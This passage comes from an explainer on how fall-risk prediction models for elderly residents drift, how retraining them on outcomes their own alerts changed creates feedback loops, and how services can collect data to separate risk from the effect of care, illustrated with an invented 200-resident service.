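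Fujiwara and colleagues tested models that forecast sensor readings after sudden changes, not models for residents' care. CALIPER would need at least 69 past situations for the 22 features that Skubic and colleagues started with, or about ten weeks of daily data from one resident. If the software pooled data from all 200 residents, the data might pass the test within days, before the service had recorded any four-week outcomes. The test could help decide when a new baseline is ready, but the standard error of the planned correction is a better guide for the fall model.

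### A watch update in the invented service

Suppose all 200 residents wear the same type of watch, which measures their walking speed, and a firmware update makes the watches read 0.05 m/s too high. As in the earlier sensor fault, ten of the 40 slow walkers now appear to walk faster than 0.8 m/s. The model therefore predicts too few falls, and three more residents fall without an alert.

If the service waited for a measured drop in accuracy, it would take about 45 weeks for the excess of falls to reach two standard deviations. Because staff know about the watch update, they can act on the first day. They postpone any planned refit so that it does not mix readings from before and after the update, and the physiotherapist keeps visiting residents whose readings crossed 0.8 m/s when their watch updated.

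The service then measures the error. Watches update on different days, so after two weeks perhaps 100 residents have the new firmware and 100 do not. The analyst compares how much the average speed changed in each group, which removes any seasonal effect they share. If the change in a resident's speed over that time ordinarily has a standard deviation of 0.08 m/s, the standard error of the comparison is 0.08 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.011 m/s. The service can therefore easily detect an error of 0.05 m/s without using fall records.

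The correction may not suit everyone. Each group has only ten frame users, so the standard error is 0.036 m/s, which is too large to show whether the update affects them differently. A physiotherapist can instead time these residents over a measured distance while they wear the watch.

| Response | Score for the ten misread residents | Expected fallers | Fallers without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
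| No change | 5% | 17.5 | 11 |
| Recalibrate the intercept | 6% | 20 | 11 |
| Subtract 0.05 m/s from new readings | 30% | 20 | 8 |

Recalibrating the intercept corrects the total but leaves the ten residents without alerts. It also raises the other slow walkers' scores to 34 per cent, although their risk has not changed. If refitted on new readings, the model could learn that 0.85 m/s now marks a slow walker, but it would need months of fall data to estimate a difference that the service can measure in two weeks.

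The service should therefore subtract 0.05 m/s from readings from the new firmware, apply the same correction when it compares them with residents' baselines, and leave the model's weights unchanged. The corrected version still has to pass the service's release checks. If falls later exceed the corrected predictions, staff should look for another cause, such as a new medicine, before recalibrating.

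If the update has changed readings unpredictably, no single correction will work. The service can check whether the motion detectors' measurements agree with the watches' readings from before the update and, if they do, estimate walking speed from the detectors instead. If they don't, the developers have to redesign the model without the watches' speed readings or collect at least a year of new readings and outcomes to refit it.

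## Retraining on outcomes the model has already changed

If an alert leads a physiotherapist to visit a resident, the fall records show how often that resident falls with extra help. Such records are model-influenced data, meaning data the service collected after the model's alerts had changed the resident's care. Developers who recalibrate or refit a model on these records assume that they show how risky each resident's readings are, so the retrained model can give low scores to the people whom the alerts protect.

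### How a prevented fall lowers the score

Suppose the invented service has a new model that gives 50 of its 200 residents a score of 30 per cent, well above the alert threshold of 20 per cent. The score is right, because 15 of the 50 would fall within four weeks without extra care. Of the other 150 residents, 5 would fall. The physiotherapist's visits prevent 6 of the 15 falls, so only 9 of the 50 residents (18 per cent) fall.

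Developers then refit the model on these outcomes. It now gives the same readings a score of 18 per cent, so the alerts and visits stop and the 15 falls return. At the next refit, the score goes back to 30 per cent and the visits resume.

| Invented model | Outcomes in its training data | Score for the 50 | Visits | Falls among the 50 | Falls in the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Without visits | 30% | Yes | 9 | 14 |
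| First retraining | With visits | 18% | No | 15 | 20 |
| Second retraining | Without visits | 30% | Yes | 9 | 14 |
| Third retraining | With visits | 18% | No | 15 | 20 |

Every model in the table matches the outcomes it was fitted to. If the service retrains once a year, each year without visits has 78 more falls than a year with visits.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) explains the error by comparing what the two models estimate. The original model estimates P(Y|X), the chance of a fall in a service without alerts. The retrained model estimates P(Y|X, do(original scores)), the chance of a fall when staff are given the original scores ("do" marks an action). Once the new scores replace the original ones, staff no longer receive the original scores, so the estimate no longer applies.

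The visits have caused concept drift, because the same readings now carry a lower risk. The handrails and night lights in the earlier example had the same effect, and the fall records would look alike in both cases. Lower scores were correct after the handrails were installed, because a handrail stays on the wall whatever the model predicts. But visits stop when the score drops, so a lower score would remove the protection that justified it. Liley and colleagues describe routine updating as treating all of a model's errors as the result of changes independent of its predictions, when some result from actions those predictions prompted.

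The cycle doesn't catch every resident. If care prevents a share e of falls, a resident whose risk without care is p loses her visits after retraining when

p × (1 − e) < 0.20 ≤ p

With e at 0.4, residents with risks from 20 to about 33 per cent are in danger of losing their visits. A resident at 50 per cent keeps hers because her new score is 30. The range widens as visits become more effective, and would extend to 50 per cent if they prevented 60 per cent of falls.

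A 40 per cent reduction in falls is plausible. According to ARC East Midlands' *Reducing falls in care homes*, a randomised trial found that a programme of risk checklists and staff training reduced falls among care-home residents by 43 per cent. The programme was not a response to sensor alerts, so this figure is only a rough guide to what visits prompted by alerts might achieve.

The swing may be less complete in practice because exercises and grab rails keep helping after the visits end, whereas Liley and colleagues mostly assume that effects wear off before the next update. Even if half the benefit lasted, 12 of the 50 would still fall, and that 24 per cent rate is enough to bring the alerts back.

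Keeping old records in the training data delays the mistake. Suppose the developers have one year of outcomes from before the alerts began and refit the model on the full history every year. After a year of visits, the average rate among the 50 is 24 per cent, so the alerts continue. It drops below 20 per cent only after the sixth year. By then, the oldest records may be misleading for other reasons, such as new sensors or frailer residents.

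A smaller update can help too, though partly by luck. Recalibrating only the intercept lowers the 50 residents' score to about 22 per cent, just high enough for their visits to continue. It also lowers everyone else's score from 3.3 to 2.2 per cent, although nothing has changed for them. Recalibrating the slope as well lowers the 50 residents' score to exactly 18 per cent, and their visits stop.

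Retraining can also make a model underestimate a known risk. Liley and colleagues give the example of a drug that makes emergency admission more likely. Doctors who see the scores take patients off the drug, but the model is refitted to the earlier prescriptions and the later outcomes, so the drug looks safer than it is. In the invented service, suppose 20 residents take a sedative that gives each a 50 per cent chance of a fall. After the alerts, doctors withdraw it from 15 of them, and their risk drops to 20 per cent. The records still list all 20 as taking it on the day of the score, and 5.5 of them fall on average. A refitted model would therefore estimate the risk for someone starting the sedative at 27.5 per cent instead of 50 per cent.

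### Closer watching and less walking

Alerts can also push later scores up. Staff may check more often on residents with high scores and so learn of falls they would otherwise have missed. Suppose two groups of 40 residents have the same true risk, and ten people fall in each. The original model mistakenly flags only the first group. Staff learn of nine falls in that group and six in the other. The refitted model scores the first group at 22.5 per cent and the second at 15 per cent, so the same 40 residents get alerts again. More data won't correct this, because staff never record the falls they miss.

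*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) cites an analysis of the same flaw in predictive policing. If police patrol where they have recorded the most crime and count only the crime they discover, a slight difference between two areas can eventually lead them to send every patrol to one of them.

Visits to flagged residents can prevent falls yet appear ineffective, because they also help staff learn of falls they would otherwise miss. Suppose 25 flagged residents would fall without visits, and staff would learn of 15 of those falls. With visits, only 15 residents fall, but staff learn of every fall. The record would show 15 falls with or without visits, even though the visits prevented ten.

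Some responses to an alert may cause falls, making the prediction self-fulfilling. Suppose the model estimates some residents' risk of falling at 25 per cent when it is really 10 per cent, and their carers discourage them from walking alone. At first they have fewer chances to fall. But if months of sitting weaken their legs until their risk rises to 25 per cent, the data used for the next refit will make the original estimate look correct.

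How often this happens in monitored homes is unknown, because the home studies described earlier did not measure how carers' actions after an alert affected residents' walking. It is plausible, though, since the Hokkaido study tentatively linked inactive winters to weaker legs.

Serious injuries can help distinguish a real increase in falls from better recording, because staff learn of almost every broken hip even when they rarely check on a resident. If recorded falls rise among flagged residents but fractures do not, closer monitoring is the more likely explanation. However, a service with 200 residents would need years to record enough fractures to be sure.

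### Two hospital simulations with opposite errors

The best-known measurements are several years old and come from simulations on hospital records. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* summarises an October 2023 simulation study of 130,000 critical-care admissions in New York and Boston. The researchers simulated staff acting on a model's warnings, varied how often staff acted and how well the treatment worked, and then trained models on the altered outcomes.

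| Simulated use | Loss |
|---|---|
| Mortality model retrained once after use | 9–39% of specificity |
| New mortality model trained after a kidney-injury model was in use | 8–15% of specificity |
| Both models in use at once | 1–28% of each model's effective accuracy |

Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. The researchers held sensitivity, the share of deaths the model catches, at 90 per cent. When treatment prevents a death, the new training data record the patient as a survivor, but with the readings of someone who was dying. The retrained model is then worse at distinguishing patients who will die from those who will survive, so it has to flag more people who would have survived anyway to keep catching 90 per cent of deaths. In a service where 180 residents do not fall, a drop in specificity from 80 to 60 per cent would double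 the false alarms from 36 to 72.

The kidney model could damage the mortality model because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths. A home service with separate models for falls and infections could have the same problem. If a nurse treats a resident's bladder infection early, the resident may avoid a fall that her readings made likely, and the fall model's next training set will include her as someone who looked frail but did not fall. The fall model may never have flagged her, so the reason would not be in its alert records.

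Adam and colleagues simulated what happens when doctors trust a model that wrongly predicts death, using 31,269 intensive-care stays in Boston, about 10 per cent of which ended in death. They assumed that a doctor who trusts such a prediction gives palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. Each trusted false alarm therefore changed a label from "survived" to "died", and the model learned from that label at its next update.

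The models started with a false-positive rate of 20 per cent, meaning that they flagged a fifth of the patients who would survive. When doctors trusted every prediction, the rate kept rising with repeated updates. The researchers reset the alert threshold each time to bring the rate back to 20 per cent, but they could only use data that already included survivors wrongly recorded as deaths. With logistic regression, the c-statistic hardly changed, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order while the alert threshold shifted.

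Refitting on the past year alone was among the worst ways to update the model, while refitting on all the data slowed the damage. This conflicts with the case for short training windows after a sudden change. A random forest updated every year did much better than one never updated when the model's predictions did not affect outcomes, but worse when they did.

Simulated doctors who trusted only some of the model's predictions also slowed the rise. In one version, the share they trusted was one minus the model's false-positive rate on its original training data. This helped with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, but not with the random forest. The random forest's alert threshold rose, which made the model look better on the old data, so the doctors went on trusting it.

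Two hospital examples in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, explain why the two simulations disagree. A warning of readmission leads to help that prevents it, making the prediction wrong, whereas a warning of death can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, which makes the predicted death more likely.

| | Care prevents the outcome | Trust in a false alarm causes it |
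|---|---|---|
| Labels that change | Would-be fallers become "no fall" | Safe residents become "fell" |
| Scores after retraining | Too low | Too high |
| Alerts after retraining | Stop, and may later return | Spread to more people |
| Likely error if staff trust the scores | They withdraw useful care | They continue harmful or needless care |

For falls, the first column is usually more realistic, because a physiotherapist's visit rarely causes a healthy resident to fall. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. In the invented service, the worst case would be that the alert caused falls in all 35 flagged residents who would not otherwise have fallen. But the choice of label can bring a service closer to that case. If developers predict "moved to a care home" instead of "fell", a family that trusts a high score may arrange the move, and the label then records a decision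 that the score prompted.

Adam and colleagues propose checking for the kind of feedback they describe by testing whether sensitivity rises after deployment. This test would miss the case in the first column. In the invented service, the visits lower sensitivity from 75 to 64 per cent because they prevent falls only among residents who had an alert. Sensitivity can also rise without this feedback, for example when frailer residents move in.

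Fewer tests have used real deployments. The live hospital systems in Kopanitsa's study were not retrained, so the study could not measure this effect. The effect could occur in fall programmes that are already running. The Association for Project Management's *How AI driven Norfolk project is transforming patient care* describes an English council that uses a model to find residents at high risk of falling and offers them early support. If the council retrains the model on these residents' later falls, each fall that the support prevented will count as evidence that the resident was at low risk.

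The Norfolk model's inputs could change too. Its second pilot added records of services such as the council's handyman scheme. If a call to a flagged resident leads to the handyman fitting a grab rail, her record gains an entry that the model may associate with falls, and her score could rise as a result. Fybish and Susnjak call this a feature feedback loop.

### When repeated retraining settles

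*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives a general theory of predictions that influence the outcome they predict. It covers both kinds of feedback and shows when repeated retraining stops changing the model.

Suppose staff in the invented service have no alert threshold and instead give more care to residents with higher scores. Among the 50, let

fall rate = 30% − 0.4 × score

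A score of 30 per cent still leads to a fall rate of 18 per cent. Successive refits now give 18, 22.8, 20.9 and 21.6 per cent, and the score settles at 21.4. At that score, 21.4 per cent of the group fall, so another refit leaves the score unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

With the 20 per cent threshold, no score is stable, because any score of 20 or more leads to a rate of 18 per cent and any lower score leads to a rate of 30 per cent. If the outcome changed continuously with the prediction, at least one prediction would come true after its publication. That rule does not apply here because the outcome jumps at the alert threshold. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, trace the rule to work on economic and election forecasts in 1954.

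Even where a stable model exists, retraining may not reach it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit, γ is how sharply the model's training error rises as its parameters move away from their best values, and β is how strongly a change in the data alters the slope of that error. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the gradual example this factor is 0.4, so the score starts 8.6 points from its final value and is 3.4 points away after one refit. If any one of these assumptions fails, convergence is no longer guaranteed.

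Liley and colleagues reach a matching result for risk scores. If raising the score by one point near its stable value lowers the true risk by a point or more, repeated refits generally leave the score alternating between two values, as in the table of visits.

A stable model can still be bad for residents. At the stable score of 21.4 per cent, an average of 10.7 of the 50 residents fall, compared with nine at the original score of 30 per cent. The comparison is not quite fair, because the higher score used more of the physiotherapist's time. But Liley and colleagues hold the cost of care fixed and still find a case where retraining settles on scores that prevent fewer bad outcomes than they could. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected under such a model give no reason to doubt it.

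The most accurate model is not necessarily the one that residents need. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias moves towards whatever the model predicts. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 in their notation, the stable model correctly predicts a 62.5 per cent chance of the likelier side. The model with the smallest average error predicts 66.7 per cent, when the true chance is then 63.3 per cent. Its predictions are less well calibrated, but they push the coin further from even odds, which makes it easier to predict. If the outcome were a fall, developers who chose a model purely for accuracy could choose one that made high-risk residents more likely to fall.

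Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the model's influence is strong. In the simplest version, the average outcome is s + βh, where s is the part that does not depend on the model, h is the model's prediction, and β now stands for the strength of the feedback. Two retrainings are enough to work out both parts. In the gradual example, the scores are 30, 18 and 22.8 per cent, so

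β = (22.8 − 18) / (18 − 30) = −0.4

s = 18 + 0.4 × 30 = 30 per cent

In theory, a service could calculate what the risk would be without visits while continuing to provide them. The calculation only works if staff respond to scores in the same proportion every year and nothing else drifts. Chance is also a problem in a small service. With 650 scores a year from 50 residents, the difference between two years' fall rates has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points even if falls are independent, which is nearly half the 4.8-point change in the calculation.

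Hardt also proves that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining settle when the feedback is strongly self-reinforcing. In the simplest version, the penalised predictions are in the right proportion to one another but are the wrong size. That may be good enough for ranking videos, Hardt's example, but a service that sends an alert when a prediction reaches 20 per cent needs the size to be right.

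### When lower accuracy means better care

The visits make the original model look worse even before retraining. Alert precision drops from 30 to 18 per cent and the c-statistic from 0.78 to 0.71. An engineer who saw only those figures might withdraw the model, even though six fewer people now fall in each period.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when a change in the c-statistic means benefit and when it means harm. The answer depends on what care people received before the model arrived. The next table applies their reasoning to the invented service, on the assumption that visits prevent 40 per cent of anyone's falls.

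| Invented care before the model | Care with the model | c-statistic before | c-statistic after | Falls before | Falls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No visits | Visits for the 50 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 20 | 14 |
| Visits for all 200 | Visits for the 50 only | 0.77 | 0.71 | 12 | 14 |
| No restrictions | Carers keep the 50 in their chairs | 0.78 | 0.81 | 20 | 25 |

In the first two rows the c-statistic drops to the same value, but the model helps residents in one and harms them in the other. In the third row, restricting the 50 residents' walking causes five more falls, and the model appears to have improved.

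The paper's example is radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. A hospital wants to treat fewer patients, so it uses a survival model to select those likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped. Because they die sooner, the model separates long from short survivors even better than before.

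Calibration can mislead in the same way. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after staff start to use it, either it did not change anyone's care or the change made no difference on average to people with the same readings. If 30 per cent of the 50 residents still fall after a year of visits, the visits are not working. A home service that checks calibration first, as the hospital evidence on drift suggests, should therefore expect a successful alert system to fail the check. The service needs to know who received visits to interpret the result.

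The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a past in which either everyone or no one was treated. In a real home service, only some residents already had a physiotherapist, and the mix of residents changes. The table is therefore a reason not to rely on accuracy figures alone, but it can't be used to diagnose a particular service. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend tracking changes in care and in people's outcomes. They add that a before-and-after comparison of outcomes can mislead if other policies changed at the same time or if outcomes were already improving.

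### Falls before and after sensors in Dorset

Recorded outcomes can change substantially after a care home installs monitoring, as a pilot in the English county of Dorset shows. The Local Government Association's case study *Dorset Council* describes a plan to put 184 acoustic sensors into six care homes between January and March 2025, to pick up sounds and movement such as coughing or a resident getting out of bed. BCP Council's *acoustic monitoring in care homes pilot shows reduction* reports that total falls were 49.2 per cent lower after installation than before, unwitnessed bedroom falls 58.2 per cent lower and hospital transfers 79.3 per cent lower. These figures cover the whole pilot, but a Dorset councillor said separately that five of the six homes saw positive outcomes.

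A before-and-after comparison does not isolate the cause. The council invited homes to express an interest, and managers may be more likely to volunteer after a bad run of falls, which would probably have eased anyway. Residents may have moved in or died, and the two periods may have covered different seasons. Ally Cares, which supplies the system, says the evaluation adjusted for reporting periods of different length, but that adjustment does not rule out any of these explanations.

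The pilot also changed how staff learned of falls. Two thirds of the homes reduced their scheduled night checks, according to the local news outlet Blackmore Vale. With fewer checks, staff could miss some falls, though the sensors could alert them to others. If staff now reach a resident within moments of a fall, they may record it as witnessed. That would lower the count of unwitnessed falls without preventing any, but it could not explain the drop in total falls.

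Other English projects report reductions of similar size. NHS Surrey and Sussex's *Falls prevention and detection technology cuts hospital admissions in half* reports a 57 per cent drop in total falls in a pilot of the same supplier's system, and Lancaster University's *Lancashire and South Cumbria Care home falls cut by a third* evaluates smart lights. The 43 per cent reduction in the staff-training trial is stronger evidence of cause, because that trial assigned homes to the programme at random.

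None of these projects tested the effect of retraining a fall model on the later records, but the size of the changes suggests how much could go wrong. If a group's risk was 30 per cent before installation, a 49.2 per cent reduction would bring it to about 15 per cent, and a reduction of one third would bring it to 20 per cent, the invented service's alert threshold. If the sensors caused the drop, the retrained model's lower scores would be right only while the sensors stayed in use and staff kept responding to them.

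## Collecting training data that separates risk from care

The fall records of the 50 flagged residents in the invented service show how often they fall when a physiotherapist visits them. To decide who needs visits, the service has to know how often they would fall without them. It can learn this only if some similar residents go without visits, or if it makes assumptions about how often the visited residents would otherwise have fallen.

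### Risk without extra care and risk under current care

Let A be 1 if a resident gets extra care (here, a visit) after she is scored, and 0 if she gets only usual care. Y(0) is her outcome without the extra care, and Y(1) is her outcome with it. She has only one of these outcomes in any four-week period, so nobody can observe both.

risk without extra care = P(Y(0) = 1 | X)

risk under current care = P(Y = 1 | X)

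The 50 flagged residents have a 30 per cent risk of falling without visits and an 18 per cent risk with them. A physiotherapist choosing whom to visit needs the risk without visits, because the other figure already includes the benefit of visiting. A manager planning staff for the coming month needs the risk with visits, since the service should prepare for the 14 falls that will probably happen rather than the 20 expected without visits.

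Neither figure measures how much a visit helps, which is P(Y(0) = 1 | X) − P(Y(1) = 1 | X). A resident with weak legs and a resident who faints may both have a 30 per cent risk without extra care. Exercises might reduce the risk to 10 per cent for the resident with weak legs but hardly change it for the one who faints.

A service can estimate the risk without extra care in several ways.

| Method | Data it needs | Main assumption | How it fails |
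|---|---|---|---|
| Care as a model input | A log of alerts and care, covering residents with and without visits | The recorded features explain who got a visit | Staff visited residents who looked shakier than their readings |
| Reweighting | The same log and each resident's chance of a visit | As above, and everyone had some chance of going without | A few residents get enormous weights |
| Discarding suspect labels | Alert records and older training data | The remaining records still represent high-risk residents | Recent changes among flagged residents go unseen |
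| Hold-out group | Outcomes of randomly chosen residents without alerts | Staff treat them as they would if there were no model | Too few falls, or staff guess the scores |
| Random care near the threshold | A random draw for borderline scores | Visits mostly follow the draw | It gives no information about the highest risks |
| Staggered introduction | Several homes that start alerts in random order | Nothing else changes as each home starts | The comparison ends when the last home starts |

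### A log of alerts and care

All these methods depend on knowing who received what care. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Akhil Vaid, who led the simulation on 130,000 critical-care admissions, recommends that health systems promptly start tracking the people affected by model predictions.

For each score, a home service should store the features as they stood that day, the model version, whether an alert went out, what staff did and when, and their reason. It should also log extra care that no alert prompted, because a visit made on a carer's hunch can change the outcome just as much. It should keep the same records for residents who had no alerts.

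Missing entries can make helpful visits look useless. Suppose all 50 flagged residents get visits but staff log only 40. The other ten appear to have had no extra care, yet their fall rate is also 18 per cent, so an analyst would conclude that visits do nothing. Some help is hard to log, such as a carer walking a little closer to a resident after seeing her score.

### Adding care as a model input

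With a good log, developers can fit a model that uses both the readings and the care, P(Y|X, A), and then calculate each score with A set to 0. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a hospital model of this kind. It predicts each patient's risk of an unplanned return within 30 days, with and without a follow-up appointment five days after discharge.

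The method assumes that, among residents with the same recorded features, those who received care would have had the same risk without it as those who didn't receive it. Statisticians call this conditional exchangeability. The assumption can fail if, for example, a nurse can arrange visits for only 25 of the 50 flagged residents and picks those who look shakiest, because the recorded features may not include how shaky they looked.

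| Invented group | Risk without a visit | Visited? | Recorded falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 who look shaky | 40% | Yes | 6 (24%) |
| 25 who look steady | 20% | No | 5 (20%) |

The fitted model gives all 50 a risk of 20 per cent without extra care, but their true average is 30 per cent. It also makes visits appear to cause falls. If the nurse had recorded who looked shaky, and some shaky residents had gone without a visit, developers could have compared shaky residents who were visited with those who were not. But developers cannot prove from the log alone that it records every reason for a visit.

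Timing can also make visits look more effective than they are. If a resident falls on day 2, before a visit due on day 5, the log may show a fall without a visit. Developers should classify residents by the decision staff made on the day of the score, not by whether the visit took place before a fall.

### Reweighting residents who went without care

Reweighting uses only the residents who had no extra care and counts each of them more heavily if people like her usually get it. If e(X) is the chance that a resident with features X gets a visit, the average risk without extra care among n residents is

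(1/n) × Σ (1 − A) × Y / (1 − e(X)), summed over all n

Suppose the physiotherapist can reach only 80 per cent of the 50 flagged residents and a random draw decides which ones.

| Invented group | Residents | Chance of a visit | Not visited | Their falls | Weight | Weighted falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 80% | 10 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Others | 150 | 0% | 150 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 200 | | 160 | 8 | | 20 |

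Of the 160 unvisited residents, 8 fall, so the unweighted estimate is 5 per cent. Weighting counts each unvisited flagged resident five times, once for herself and once for each of four others who had visits. The weighted estimate is 20 falls among 200 residents, or 10 per cent, which is the true figure.

When staff decide who gets a visit, rather than a random draw, developers have to estimate e(X) from the log. To do this, Feng and colleagues propose a first phase after the model goes live in which the hospital only learns how staff respond to predictions. The estimated chances of a visit go out of date if staff come to trust the model more. The method also fails if staff choose the shakiest residents for reasons nobody records.

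The weights become unstable as visits become nearly universal. If 49 of the 50 get visits, the remaining resident has a weight of 50. The estimate for the group is then 50 falls if she falls and none if she doesn't.

### When every flagged resident gets a visit

If all 50 flagged residents get visits, 1 − e(X) is zero and there are no unvisited residents for the formula to use. Adding care as an input does not help either, because the training data include no flagged residents without a visit, so the model can only extrapolate from people at lower risk. The recorded falls are equally consistent with a high risk that visits reduced and a lower risk that visits did not change.

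| Possible truth about the 50 | Risk without visits | Share of falls that visits prevent | Recorded falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits do nothing | 18% | 0% | 9 |
| Visits help | 30% | 40% | 9 |
| Visits help a great deal | 45% | 60% | 9 |

More data from the same arrangement would make the 18 per cent figure more precise but would not show which row is true. Fybish and Susnjak note that monitoring methods that use causal reasoning have the same limit, because they work only if the data allow analysts to identify the model's effect. Feng and colleagues point out that an accurate model makes the problem worse, because staff who trust its predictions leave fewer high-risk people without care.

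### Discarding suspect labels

Adam and colleagues tried removing labels that the model might have changed. In their simulation, a trusted false alarm turned a survivor into a death, so the suspect labels were deaths among patients whom the model had flagged. They tested three rules before each update:

- discard every patient whom the model flagged;
- discard deaths at random until the death rate returned to its original level;
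- discard the flagged patients with the lowest predicted risks, on the theory that these were the likeliest false alarms.

The first rule came closest to an ideal method that removed exactly the false labels, the second did nearly as well, and the third did worst. Discarding flagged patients also improved the c-statistic when there was no feedback, so the gain did not come only from removing false labels.

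Prevented falls create the opposite error, because the suspect labels are the "no fall" records of flagged residents. Of the 50 flagged residents, nine fall and 41 do not. If developers discard the records of those 41, everyone left in the group has fallen, and the model learns a risk of 100 per cent. Discarding only 20 of the 41 would recover the true 30 per cent, but developers could work out how many to discard only if they already knew the true risk.

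Discarding all 50 avoids this. The model then relies on data about flagged residents from before the alerts began, as it did in the simulation, where the original training data stayed in use. That is a reasonable stopgap for a year or so. But if a new sedative doubles the risk among flagged residents, the developers will be discarding every record that could show the increase.

### Monitoring residents who receive no extra care

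A service also needs to know whether its current model still correctly predicts the risk residents would face without extra care. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) examined whether a hospital could check this using only patients who received standard care. They adapted the cumulative sum chart to track calibration in that group and proved that the adapted chart works under either of two conditions.

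Fall rates among unvisited residents can show how the risk of falling without visits is changing, under either of two assumptions. The first, conditional exchangeability, is that staff have no unrecorded reasons for choosing whom to visit that are related to the risk of falling. The second allows such reasons, provided that they bias the results by a constant amount. For example, unvisited residents with a score of 30 per cent may always fall 5 percentage points less often than everyone with that score would without visits. If the fall rate among these unvisited residents rose from 25 to 35 per cent, the rate for everyone with that score without visits would also have risen by 10 points.

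The researchers simulated clinicians who ignored the model, who treated patients in proportion to their predicted risk, or who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50 per cent and nearly nobody below it. When risk changed most among the highest-risk patients, greater trust in the model substantially delayed detection, because few of those patients went untreated. When risk also changed among low-risk patients, trust made little difference. In the invented service, data from unvisited residents would show the effect of the floor polish, which raised everyone's risk, but not the effect of the sedative, which affected only slow walkers, all of whom get alerts.

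Feng and colleagues also tested their chart on a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using past records of 2,434 patients. They counted two or more anti-sickness drugs as extra care. The chart signalled a change in late 2020 and suggested that it began in May, when the pandemic had altered both the patients and the use of these drugs. This was a realistic test of the chart but a weaker test of the feedback problem, because the model was not guiding anyone's care.

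The later study of hospital readmissions compared three checks in simulations, using either ordinary records or data from patients randomly assigned to follow-up. The most sensitive check tested whether predicted risks were too extreme in any group of patients, and it needed no weights. An unadjusted chart was sometimes the fastest and sometimes among the slowest. Follow-up was the less common option, so randomising gave more patients an appointment and left fewer without one. This sped up detection when risk changed among patients with appointments, but slowed it when risk changed among those without. Feng and colleagues concluded that ordinary records were a reasonable choice in their example. In a fall service, by contrast, outcomes without visits are rare among flagged residents, and randomly varying who gets a visit would provide more of them.

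### How large a hold-out group should be

A hold-out group consists of people whose care the model deliberately does not guide. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes choosing them at random shortly before each update, giving them the best usual care without a score, and training the new model on their outcomes. Residents who had a score but no visit are not a substitute, because staff saw the score before deciding whether to visit.

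The held-out group measures the risk when no model is in use. This differs slightly from the risk without a visit, because carers can still call a physiotherapist for a resident who seems unsteady. The risk without the model is the right comparison for deciding whether alerts add anything to carers' own judgement.

A larger group makes the next model more accurate but leaves more people without its help. If N people pass through the service between updates and n of them are held out, the total cost is

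cost(n) = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost for a person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a person whose score comes from a model trained on n people. k₂ falls quickly at first and then levels off, so the total has a minimum.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. They assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, or 400,000 women between updates. The best group size was 10,271 women, or 2.6 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method gave 13,313 but almost the same expected number of cases, 8,164 compared with 8,172, so the exact size matters little. A slightly too large group is safer than one that is too small, because the expected number of cases can rise steeply when the group is too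 small.

The figure of 10,271 is only an illustration. The researchers had no access to the original patient data and estimated the model's accuracy from synthetic data.

Small services are at a disadvantage. Under the paper's simplest assumption about how accuracy improves with data, the best hold-out group size grows with the square root of the population size, N, so a population 100 times larger needs a group only ten times larger. If the invented service holds out 20 of its 200 residents, about five of them will be at high risk. In a year, these five produce 65 scores, which give an estimate of their 30 per cent risk with a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. That is barely precise enough to distinguish the risk from 18 per cent, and repeated falls by the same person would make the estimate less certain. Without alerts, the five would have about eight more falls a year.

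All 20 together would have about 26 falls a year. That is too few to refit a model, since refitting on about 60 deaths went badly in the lung-transplant study. A small service could use the group to check or recalibrate its model, but would need to pool data with other services to retrain one.

Staff can also undermine the comparison. If carers learn that the model responds to slow night-time walks to the bathroom, they may start watching for them in held-out residents too. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning each member of staff to one group only, or randomising whole sites.

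Hardt's calculation from successive retrainings avoids a hold-out group but assumes that nothing else drifts, and a service usually retrains because it suspects drift.

### A random draw near the alert threshold

A service can instead randomise visits only among residents whose risk scores are close to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20 per cent and a later model gives 40 residents scores spread evenly between 15 and 25 per cent. Normally the 20 residents above the threshold would get visits. The service could choose 20 of the 40 at random, while still visiting everyone who scores above 25 per cent.

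The physiotherapist makes the same number of visits under the usual rule and the draw. If a visit prevents 40 per cent of falls, the usual rule prevents 1.8 falls in four weeks and the draw prevents 1.6, so the draw leads to about 2.6 more falls a year. The draw lets the service compare the fall rate without visits, 20 per cent, to the rate with visits, 12 per cent. If falls are independent, the difference reaches two standard errors after about eight four-week periods. Because the service knows each resident's chance of a visit, it does not have to guess why staff chose her.

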